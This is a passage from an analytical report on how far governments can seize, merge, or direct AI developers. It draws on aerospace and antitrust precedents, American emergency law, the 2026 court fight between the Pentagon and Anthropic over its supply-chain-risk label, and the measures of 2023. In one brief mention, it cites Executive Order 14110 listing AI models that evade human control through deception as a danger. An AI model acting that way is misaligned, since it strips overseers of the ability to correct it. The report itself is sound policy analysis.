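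The new rules clearly hurt American companies, but it is difficult to say by how much. Leung reports that their share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999 and attributes this to the rules, though most of the fall must have come before they took effect. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 65% in 1997–1999 to 40% in 2001–2002, which fits the timing of the rules better, but stronger foreign competitors may have caused part of that decline.

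Individual customers' complaints are easier to connect to the rules. Licensing requirements delayed shipments of parts as harmless as screws. Germany's DaimlerChrysler Aerospace decided to drop its American subcontractors, and Telesat Canada bought from a French company to avoid licensing trouble with its usual American suppliers. Some American officials worried that the rules were weakening the military's domestic suppliers and would make the military more dependent on foreign ones.

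Loral paid $20 million and Hughes paid $32 million to settle, although the investigations had not produced conclusive evidence against them. They wanted to remain eligible for export licences. A government that controls a licence can therefore punish a company without winning in court. The same pressure would work on AI companies with foreign customers, even though the government buys little from them, so the satellite rules are probably a more useful precedent for AI than the 1993 mergers.

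### Why the state kept its hold

Leung bases the finding that a state keeps more control over an industry that depends on its orders mainly on aerospace, where most companies could not survive without government orders. Such a government can let its own laboratories fall behind, because it can buy what the companies invent. It can also pass laws the companies dislike, because they cannot easily give up their main customer.

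Suppose one company gets 80% of its revenue from the government and another gets 2%. If officials threaten to cancel half of the government's orders from each, the first company would lose 40% of its revenue and the second 1%. The first will probably comply. By the earlier test of whether a company can refuse and carry on with its business, officials are directing the first company even if every contract is formally voluntary.

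Newer companies also depend on the government. SpaceX, which presents itself as a private venture to settle space, had DARPA as its first outside investor in 2004, and a NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station was critical to its stability. The government depends on companies too. When Leung was writing, commercial satellites supplied about 80% of the American military's capacity for satellite communications and sending images. Neither side could easily do without the other, which may be why they rarely fought over anything except exports.

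Engineers also put up little resistance. Aerospace researchers mostly thought of themselves as part of the company or agency that employed them, and Leung found no public backlash against aerospace firms for selling to the state. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had joined a company that made its money from advertising, and many had never expected to work on weapons.

Leung also distinguishes defense-first technologies, which the state first pursued for military ends, from civilian-first ones. She classes aerospace and cryptography as defense-first and biotechnology as civilian-first. She thinks it plausible that a state would try harder to stop a defense-first technology from spreading, and that companies and researchers would have more freedom with a civilian-first one, but she says her evidence is insufficient to test this.

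Her own cases give some reason to doubt that military origins make state control last. Cryptography also began in defense, but the state lost formal control of it once most buyers were private. Three cases are only suggestive, but whether the state is the main customer seems to matter more than whether it was involved first.

Despite DARPA's early funding, AI is probably closer to a civilian-first technology, and the government is only a minor customer. Leung's findings therefore suggest that the American state would have less control over AI than over aerospace. This could change if the Pentagon became a much bigger buyer. Suppose Merrow earns $10 billion a year from the public and then wins a $30 billion annual defence contract. The government would then provide 75% of its revenue, and Merrow's managers might be in Lockheed's position within a year or two, without any new law.

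### A count of inventions since the 1880s

One researcher tried to estimate how often governments control important technologies, which three case studies can't show. The forum study, written in 2024 or later, used an unpublished list of inventions from 1886 to 2023. The list covers technologies with many uses across the economy, ambitious goals that a scientific field deliberately pursued, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

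The study counts an invention as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment just before it first succeeded. A joint project with a company can qualify, but regulation alone does not. Some inventions get a fraction, such as one third for the digital computer. The results were as follows.

| Inventions | Under US government control | Total | Rate |
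|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 5.4 | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 2.3 | 12 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects, scaled to today's economy | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

The study then adjusts the overall rate for AGI in two ways. The first treats AGI as more like the expensive projects, so it counts each of those three times. With this weighting, the government controls 13.7 out of 43.5 cases, or 31%.

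The second adjustment depends on relations between the United States and China. The study uses a forecasting site's estimate of a 56% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. If the two countries are in a cold war during that decade, the wartime rate of 35% applies. For later years, the study assumes peace 70% of the time, which gives an average rate of about 24%. Weighting the two periods by the chance that AGI arrives in each produces 30%. If the decade is peaceful instead, with peace 80% of the time afterwards, the result is 20%. Quoting only 30% or 31% as the estimate for AGI leaves out this peaceful scenario.

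The study found no clear decline in government control over time, which fits poorly with Leung's account of power moving to private companies, though the sample is too small to settle the question. The study also found that the American share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. But that figure includes private spending, so it doesn't show whether the US government controls less of American research than it used to.

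#### Disputed cases

A commenter objected that the study coded control too loosely. The list scores the decoding of the human genome as zero, although the US government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The airplane also scores zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The study's author replied that the relevant inventors of the airplane were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The commenter answered that by this logic the government could never control AI, because a few academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement.

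The commenter is right that the answer depends on which stage counts as the invention. For AGI, the relevant stage is presumably the last one, when a developer has enough money and computing power to finish. The genome is therefore a better objection than the airplane, whose first success was private.

Recoding the genome as fully government-controlled raises the overall rate only from 28% to 32%, but it changes the comparison between war and peace much more. The peacetime count rises from 2.33 to 3.33 out of 12, which raises the peacetime rate from 19% to 28%. The wartime rate is then about 1.25 times the peacetime rate, down from 1.8 times. Recoding the airplane the same way raises the peacetime rate to 36% and eliminates the difference. A difference that depends on how two cases are coded should carry very little weight in a forecast.

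Sampling error is also large. Even if the list were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 28% figure would run from roughly 15% to 47%. The list is far from random, since it includes all of nanotechnology as one entry and a narrow technique for altering viruses as another. The study describes its estimates as exploratory and warns against treating them as precise probabilities.

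#### Control is not takeover

A deeper problem is that the study measures whether the government was in control when an invention first worked, not whether it had taken over the project. In most of the positive cases, the government had been running the project already. Government employees completed about 6 of the 7.7 controlled inventions, counting the Manhattan Project's staff as government employees, as the study does. Outside contractors, including university researchers, completed the other 1.7.

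AGI development is now mostly private, so the more relevant group is the 21.5 or so inventions completed outside the government. The government controlled 1.7 of these, or about 8%. This figure could be too low, because a company seized by the state would probably be counted as a government project, but none of the examples the study discusses is a seized company.

The 8% is a rough starting point for the chance that the US government will control a developer that is already ahead. It rests on fewer than two inventions, and the study counts only American control. Someone who thinks AGI would be a decisive weapon has good reason to estimate a much higher chance. But that estimate has to rest on an argument about AGI and what officials would believe about it, because the study's list contains hardly any cases in which a private company was about to finish something so dangerous.

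## What American law allowed a government to do to an AI company

Before 2024 an American president had strong legal powers to block an AI company's sales and disclosures, weaker powers to make it work for the government, and almost no power to seize it without help from Congress. Congress had passed the relevant laws with other industries in mind, so it was unclear how judges would apply them to a trained model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 settled a few of these questions.

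### Orders to a company that keeps its owners

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War, is the most obvious tool for directing a company. It lets the president require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a defence order and put it ahead of other business. The government pays for the order, and the Act protects the company from customers who sue over the resulting delays. If the Pentagon ordered half the computing power of Merrow, the invented AI company, Merrow would have to fill that order before those of other customers.

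The DPA also lets officials demand information and inspect a company's records and premises. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this part of the Act.

The DPA is less suited to changing what a company makes. Under the rules for priority orders, a supplier can generally refuse an order if the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale, if the supplier does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. Merrow could argue that limits on use are among its regular terms, that it has never sold a model without safeguards, and that its newest model is an internal tool. The Commerce Department can overrule such refusals, and a court might then have to decide whether a retrained model is a new product. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a big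 AI company, but the risk of prison might deter its managers.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the NSA used against private cryptographers in 1978, would be easier to avoid. It lets the Patent Office order an invention kept secret when a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, agencies can renew it, and the owner can claim compensation. But the Patent Office normally learns of an invention from a patent application, so a company could usually avoid an order by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

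Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export even in an office in California. If a third of an AI company's researchers were foreign citizens, a rule covering its newest training method could take them off the project until officials granted licences. Officials would then be deciding who builds the model without regulating staffing directly.

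A 1977 law on emergency economic powers also depends on a foreign connection. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes at least partly from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use this to shut out Merrow's foreign investors, but it would give him little control over Merrow's dealings with other Americans.

### Antitrust law and mergers

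No general American law lets a president order private companies to merge. Antitrust law usually prevents mergers between large competitors, so a government that wanted a single AGI project would need to set antitrust law aside and persuade the companies to combine.

In 2020 O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, looked at how the government had handled such conflicts before. He was then a policy researcher at OpenAI and an affiliate of Dafoe's group at Oxford. He searched earlier studies and court decisions for American antitrust cases that national security had influenced, and found twelve. For each one he recorded:

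- whether the same conduct raised both the security concern and the antitrust concern;
- whether the government sued or threatened to sue, or held back;
- whether the president took part;
- whether security and economic considerations pointed in opposite directions, and which prevailed.

O'Keefe found that security had influenced antitrust decisions many times over the past century, but that the government had rarely used antitrust law to pursue an unrelated security aim. When security and economic considerations conflicted, economic considerations had come to matter more over time, and presidents often settled the conflict. He warned that twelve cases support only uncertain conclusions, and that other cases may have left no public record.

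During the Second World War, national security nearly always took priority over antitrust enforcement. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted to prosecute companies that were making weapons. The War and Navy Departments complained, and President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust work from March 1942 until the end of June 1945. The government postponed about 25 cases, but it also suspended the statute of limitations and brought many cases after the war. An AI company that joined a state-backed merger would therefore want protection written into law, because an official's promise not to sue might last only as long as the emergency.

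In the early 1950s, when a British boycott of Iranian oil threatened Europe's supply, President Truman used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to exempt American oil companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate deliveries. He did so over the objections of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The DPA still offers some protection to competitors who cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Three AI developers might use it to pool chips or safety research, but they could also decline.

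The government came closer to forcing companies to share technology in the 1942 rubber case. Standard Oil had given the German company I.G. Farben the process for a synthetic rubber but refused to reveal its own process to the US Navy. After Japan cut off most natural rubber, the Justice Department sued. The settlement made two jointly owned American companies license their rubber patents free to anyone who asked, for the rest of the war. It also required the transfer of know-how, without which the patents were much less useful.

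A similar settlement could make an AI company teach its rivals how it trains its models, which would have some of the effects of a merger. However, the government would need a real antitrust violation, as it had when Standard Oil and I.G. Farben illegally divided markets between them. O'Keefe found only one case, against the United Fruit Company in 1953, in which officials used antitrust law for an unrelated security aim, and even that prosecution began for economic reasons.

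### Seizure and compensation

Congress could pass a law to nationalize an AI company, or authorize the government to buy it against its owners' wishes. It could also let the president take temporary control in wartime. President Wilson took control of the railways this way in December 1917, under a 1916 law that let him take over transport systems in time of war. The government returned them in March 1920. Private investors kept their shares throughout, but the case fits the definition of seizure because officials had physical control.

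Truman had no such law when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952. He wanted to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three less than two months later. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts still use. In plain words, it gives this test:

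- *Congress has authorised the act*: the president's power is at its strongest.
- *Congress has been silent*: the answer is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.
- *Congress has opposed the act*: the president's power is at its weakest, and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and that Congress cannot limit.

Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it, so Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. An AI company could make a similar argument, because the original DPA included a power to requisition property and Congress let it lapse in 1953. A judge might well conclude that a president who used the DPA to seize a data centre was claiming a power Congress had withdrawn.

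The Selective Service Act of 1948, a less familiar law, would help the president more. It lets him place compulsory orders for military supplies and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions, but the provision is still in force. It was written for factories and mines, and it applies only to articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A model that customers use over the internet fits that description poorly, though a computer cluster built for the Pentagon might fit it better.

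The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, for property it takes. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in 1984, so a company might be able to claim payment even if officials only copied its model.

The government could owe an enormous sum if it took a whole company. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) gives two valuations of the company, both above $1 trillion. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion on defence each year, and only Congress can appropriate the money for compensation. But the duty to pay is a weak protection in an emergency, because the government can sometimes take property first and argue about the price afterwards.

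Temporary control would cost less. Congress based the railways' compensation on their average operating income over three years. If Merrow had earned $1 billion, $3 billion and $8 billion in its last three years, that formula would give it $4 billion a year, half of its latest income, so its owners would have good reason to sue for more.

### Speech and staff

The First Amendment limits what officials can do about published research. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified blocking publication. An order to remove a model's safeguards raises the separate question of whether a company's training choices are speech. The cryptography cases suggest that computer code can be speech, but they do not settle whether a model's refusal to answer is speech.

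Officials have even less power over employees. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour except as punishment for a crime. The government can draft people into the army, but Congress never passed the civilian labour draft that Roosevelt requested in 1944. Engineers at a seized company could therefore resign. Secrecy rules might stop them from using what they knew in their next job. That would make leaving less attractive, but it would not make them productive if they stayed.

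### An order against Merrow

Suppose that China blockades Taiwan and the president, without asking Congress for a new law, signs an order to Merrow with four parts.

| What Merrow must do | Best legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply its newest model to the Pentagon before anyone else, without limits on use | DPA priority order | Merrow has never sold this version |
| Release the model to nobody else | Export controls | They do not cover ordinary sales to Americans |
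| Let officials inspect every training run and approve the next one | DPA information powers | They support inspection much better than approval |
| Keep forty named engineers in their jobs for a year | None | The Thirteenth Amendment |

The demand for priority is the strongest part, because Congress has authorised priority orders. The president's lawyers would have more trouble defending the demand to remove limits on use. If a judge decided that the Pentagon was in effect asking for a new product, the judge could strike down that demand and uphold the rest of the first part.

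The ban on releasing the model to Americans would at best fall where Congress has been silent. Merrow's lawyers would point out that Congress limited when the president can use the DPA to control civilian markets. The president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Chips might qualify during a blockade of Taiwan, but a model is harder to call scarce because Merrow can copy it at almost no cost. The government could instead use priority orders to take most of Merrow's chips, which would leave the company little capacity to serve the public.

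The legal limits protect a company only if it is willing to go to court, and Merrow's managers might obey even the legally doubtful parts. They would need export licences, security clearances and perhaps future contracts from the same officials, and they might think the emergency was real.

### Which powers the strategists considered

Bostrom's passage on prompt nationalization names no law a government would use. In 2018 Dafoe asked what legal tools governments could use to control companies, and people around him answered much of this question over the next few years. Leung focused on export controls and restrictions on researchers. O'Keefe studied antitrust law and cited a forthcoming primer on the government's tools by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and several colleagues.

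*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer and colleagues, 2021) ranked ten tools by how likely the American government was to use them on AI for national security. Research spending came first, ahead of foreign investment restrictions and export controls. Secrecy orders, the Defense Production Act, antitrust law and the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule were all in the lower half.

The work of Leung, O'Keefe and Fischer shows that well before 2024 strategists had considered most of the government's powers to direct a company. They underrated the DPA, however, and the White House used its information powers on AI developers within three years of the primer. The list of ten left out compulsory purchase, the seizure of plants, and the government's power to remove a company from the government's own supply chain. That last power became the centre of the first big legal fight between Washington and an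 AI developer.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contract terms. The company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

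On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Somewhat inconsistently, he said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

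Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no judge had to decide whether Claude without the restrictions was a new product. The government may have had a fairly good argument that it was not, because the restrictions were contractual and the government could have asked for the same model on different terms. Its argument would have been weaker if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

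Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have forced Anthropic to give in, because its cloud suppliers also sell to the Pentagon and a developer cannot carry on without its data centres. A credible ban of this kind would have counted as direction under the earlier test of whether a company can refuse and stay in business. In court, however, the government described a much narrower ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

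### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the label on two laws with different definitions. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the label based on the 2010 law in California and the one based on the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

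In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's products and move to other suppliers. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk.

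The government's conduct damaged its case. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in place. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the four-page case against Anthropic told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

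The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the second label while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

On 25 September the same three judges upheld the label, two to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)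 reports.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is strong because the majority's reading seems to cover almost any commercial model, since developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could threaten any of these developers with the same label, though it would still need a reasonable basis for thinking the refusals put military work at risk.

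Both rulings can stand. Lin's decision removed the wider ban, and the D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. The rest of the government can still use Anthropic's products.

### Direction without seizure

According to Futurism, the journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. The comparison fits the threat to use the DPA better than it fits what happened. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on Claude, but it ended up without the model. Anthropic says the label has lost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its restrictions and still became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

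The label therefore punished the company but did not let officials direct its work. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were more effective because the company could not refuse them and keep selling as before. Officials were telling it what not to do, which American law makes fairly easy. To make it build something, they would have needed the DPA or a new statute, and engineers willing to do the work.

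This limit may matter less when AGI is near. A government that mainly wants to prevent a release, or keep a model from foreigners, can do much of that through prohibitions. But if it wants a company to advance quickly on its behalf, it needs the company's cooperation, which it may find easier to pay for than to compel.

The courts were also slow. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably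 rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Almost nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the courts had not finally decided whether the label was lawful. The Supreme Court took only 55 days to undo the steel seizure, but even that could be too long in a fast takeoff. The developer would then need a judge to suspend the order in the first few days. Lin took a little over three weeks to suspend the California label, and the D.C. Circuit never suspended the other one.

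## What governments did in 2023, and which expectations it bore out

At the start of 2023 governments had many of the powers they would need to direct an AI company but had hardly used them on one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and over the following year officials in Washington, London and Beijing paid far more attention to AI than before. They did not seize any developer or merge several into one. The steps they took instead give some evidence about all four views, but much better evidence about some than others.

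### What officials were worried about

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company and later advised on American AI policy at a Washington think tank, had trouble interesting politicians in AI. In *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay reprinted by Portside, he recalls that about six years earlier members of Congress confused AI with social media, and one suggested it was a fad. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) notes that by the end of May 2023 both 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document had mentioned the risk of human extinction from AI.

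In a Financial Times essay that April, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), the British AI investor Ian Hogarth urged legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath. Congress soon held such hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) records one on 25 July, at which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified.

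All this is good evidence against the old belief that governments would not notice AI, but much weaker evidence that officials thought AGI was near. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, was probably among the better-informed politicians. In April his office announced letters to ten chief executives asking about their security strategies, limits on outsiders' access to their models, and the accuracy of their data (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2023). Three months later, his office's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023) listed false information, malware and phishing among the dangers, all of them problems with products already on sale.

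### Promises without legal force

Britain set aside £100 million in April for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, and put Hogarth in charge of it in June. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. This was a weak form of steering, because the taskforce could not compel them to provide it. But the taskforce did give the British state its own staff who could test a frontier model, which governments had mostly lacked. Its advisory board included Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Bostrom had expected intelligence agencies to take an interest in leading projects, though he had imagined them watching from outside.

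On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The agreement set no penalty for breaking it. In letters to the companies, Senator Mark Warner (2023) called the commitments "an important improvement upon the status quo". According to his office, he also asked the seven to extend their promises to less capable models, and pressed six companies that had not taken part, including Apple and Mistral AI. Two of the six, Scale AI and Stability AI, signed up in September. The government was steering companies rather than directing them, since they could decline and carry on with their business, as the other four did.

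The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group of governments, without China, then made a non-binding agreement with the leading companies that governments would help test new models before and after release. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which still had no legal power to enter a laboratory or block a model's release.

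### Rules that companies had to obey

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August. They required companies that offered services such as chatbots to the public in mainland China to use lawful training data and keep their products' output within political limits. If a service could influence public opinion, the company also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

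In practice, officials decided when a chatbot could launch, and Baidu had to wait to release Ernie. A company whose business was a public chatbot couldn't refuse and carry on, so officials were directing releases. They hardly directed research, because the measures exempted companies and institutes that developed generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. An April draft had no such exemption, so officials had narrowed their own powers during the summer, presumably because they did not want to slow the industry down.

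On 17 October the American Commerce Department tightened its 2022 rules on selling chips to China. The earlier rules restricted chips that were fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia had made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, the A800 and H800. The new rules dropped the data-exchange criterion. A chip's score was now the trillions of operations it could do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. The A800 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

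Nvidia lost Chinese sales because of the rules, but it still decided what to design and whom to sell to elsewhere, so the rules were a form of steering. They placed no duty on American AI developers, and the developers they hurt most were Chinese and outside Washington's authority.

### Executive Order 14110

The year's most important American measure was the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, he said it contained the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI risks. Most of the order told government departments to write guidance, plans and studies, but section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to give the government information.

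The text, printed in Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a sufficiently powerful model or showed an intention to. The reports had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
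- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

The order defined the models of concern by their dangers, which included helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. MIRI had worried about the last of these for years before the president put it in a legal definition.

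Until the Commerce Department chose its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. Companies also had to report any computing cluster at a single site that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to do 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A company could avoid the cluster threshold by splitting its chips between two sites, but it would still have to report any training run above the model threshold.

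Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. The duty therefore applied mostly to models that nobody had trained yet.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models.

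Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Until the government had written its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run, but they did not have to run any. This was compulsory steering, because companies had to report to the government but still decided what to build and when to release it. Convergence Analysis later described a series of policy levers in which this stage comes just before officials start approving individual training runs.

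President Trump revoked Biden's executive order with another order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The reporting duty in Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similar tasks in Trump's 2026 order on frontier models, but describes its oversight of those models as voluntary, with no licensing or advance approval. Forecasts in which state control grows one measure at a time should allow for a new president quickly revoking a measure.

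### Proposals for a takeover

Some people wanted governments to go much further. In his April essay, Hogarth described a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts would try to build AGI inside one highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and the experts could release a system for commercial use only after proving it safe.

Hogarth compared this to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together. He also wanted a practical plan for turning the leading companies into a similar organisation. These included Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. That would mean merging the companies, and almost certainly seizing them too, because CERN has no private shareholders. Hogarth thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips. He expected that models trained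 in 2024 might use up to 100 times as much computing power as the largest existing ones.

Hogarth's taskforce tested models and hired researchers, but the British government never came close to setting up an Island. Britain could not have done it alone, since most of the companies were American. Hogarth had also predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments. He was too pessimistic, because every act described above came within about seven months of his essay, without one. He might fairly answer that he meant waking them up enough to stop the race.

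In August, Jennings made the bluntest case for nationalization. He compared the most advanced models to nuclear reactors and wanted the federal government to take control of them under a "Humane AI Commission". He rejected a pause because it would mainly benefit China, and said leaving the companies alone would be like letting Westinghouse own nuclear bombs. He also expected ordinary regulation to fail, because nobody understands how the models work and a quarrelling Congress could not keep the rules up to date.

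Jennings's objection to regulation also counts against his own proposal, since a commission that owned a model would understand it no better than a regulator would. The commission would have the real advantage of being able to switch the model off without going to court. His main historical precedent is also doubtful. He writes that President Roosevelt temporarily nationalized parts of General Motors during the Second World War, but the company remained private and worked under war contracts, partly in plants the government had paid for, which is closer to government direction than to nationalization. Jennings imagined the president announcing an emergency plan within 100 days of the next inauguration, but Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day.

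A milder proposal had appeared in May, in Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. The longer version, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, proposed sorting research into tiers by risk. Companies with government clearance could take part in the most dangerous projects, and every AI company under American jurisdiction would have to follow disclosure rules for medium- and high-risk research. Despite its name, the project would not change who owned the companies. It would count as steering or direction, depending on how strict the rules were.

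At least one member of Congress was sympathetic to the idea of a merger. At an AI conference in Washington, Warner asked whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps Amazon, might make the country safer. He said the United States had had one Manhattan Project, not three. It is striking that the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee had considered the idea, but his remark did not commit him to anything, and in 2023 he dealt with AI companies by writing them letters.

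Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that police mergers, also opposed the merger idea. She criticised the argument that America must protect its dominant companies to stay ahead of other countries, and favoured competition instead (Khan 2024). OODA Loop, a technology and security site, also opposed public ownership of AI infrastructure, arguing that it would repeat old mistakes and stifle innovation.

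Nationalization was unfamiliar even to some people who already worried about AI. *Should we nationalize AI development?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the United States ban private companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a new agency. The person asking had never heard anyone propose nationalizing AI. One person answered that the government cared much less about the risk of extinction than the leading companies did, and knew less about it, so most people worried about extinction would not want a takeover yet. Someone replied that an agency staffed by the companies' former employees would inherit their concerns. The staff would plausibly keep those concerns, but they would not choose the agency's aims.

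### Scoring the four views

The table compares each view's main prediction with the events of 2023.

| View | What it predicted | What happened in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A state that sees AGI coming will seize it** | Closer monitoring, then prompt nationalization, once experts commonly believe superintelligence is near | More monitoring, and no seizure | Hardly tested, because few officials believed AGI was near |
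| **The state will steer private firms without owning them** | More law and export controls, with owners left in place | A reporting duty, tighter chip controls and voluntary commitments | Borne out, at least for a year without an emergency |
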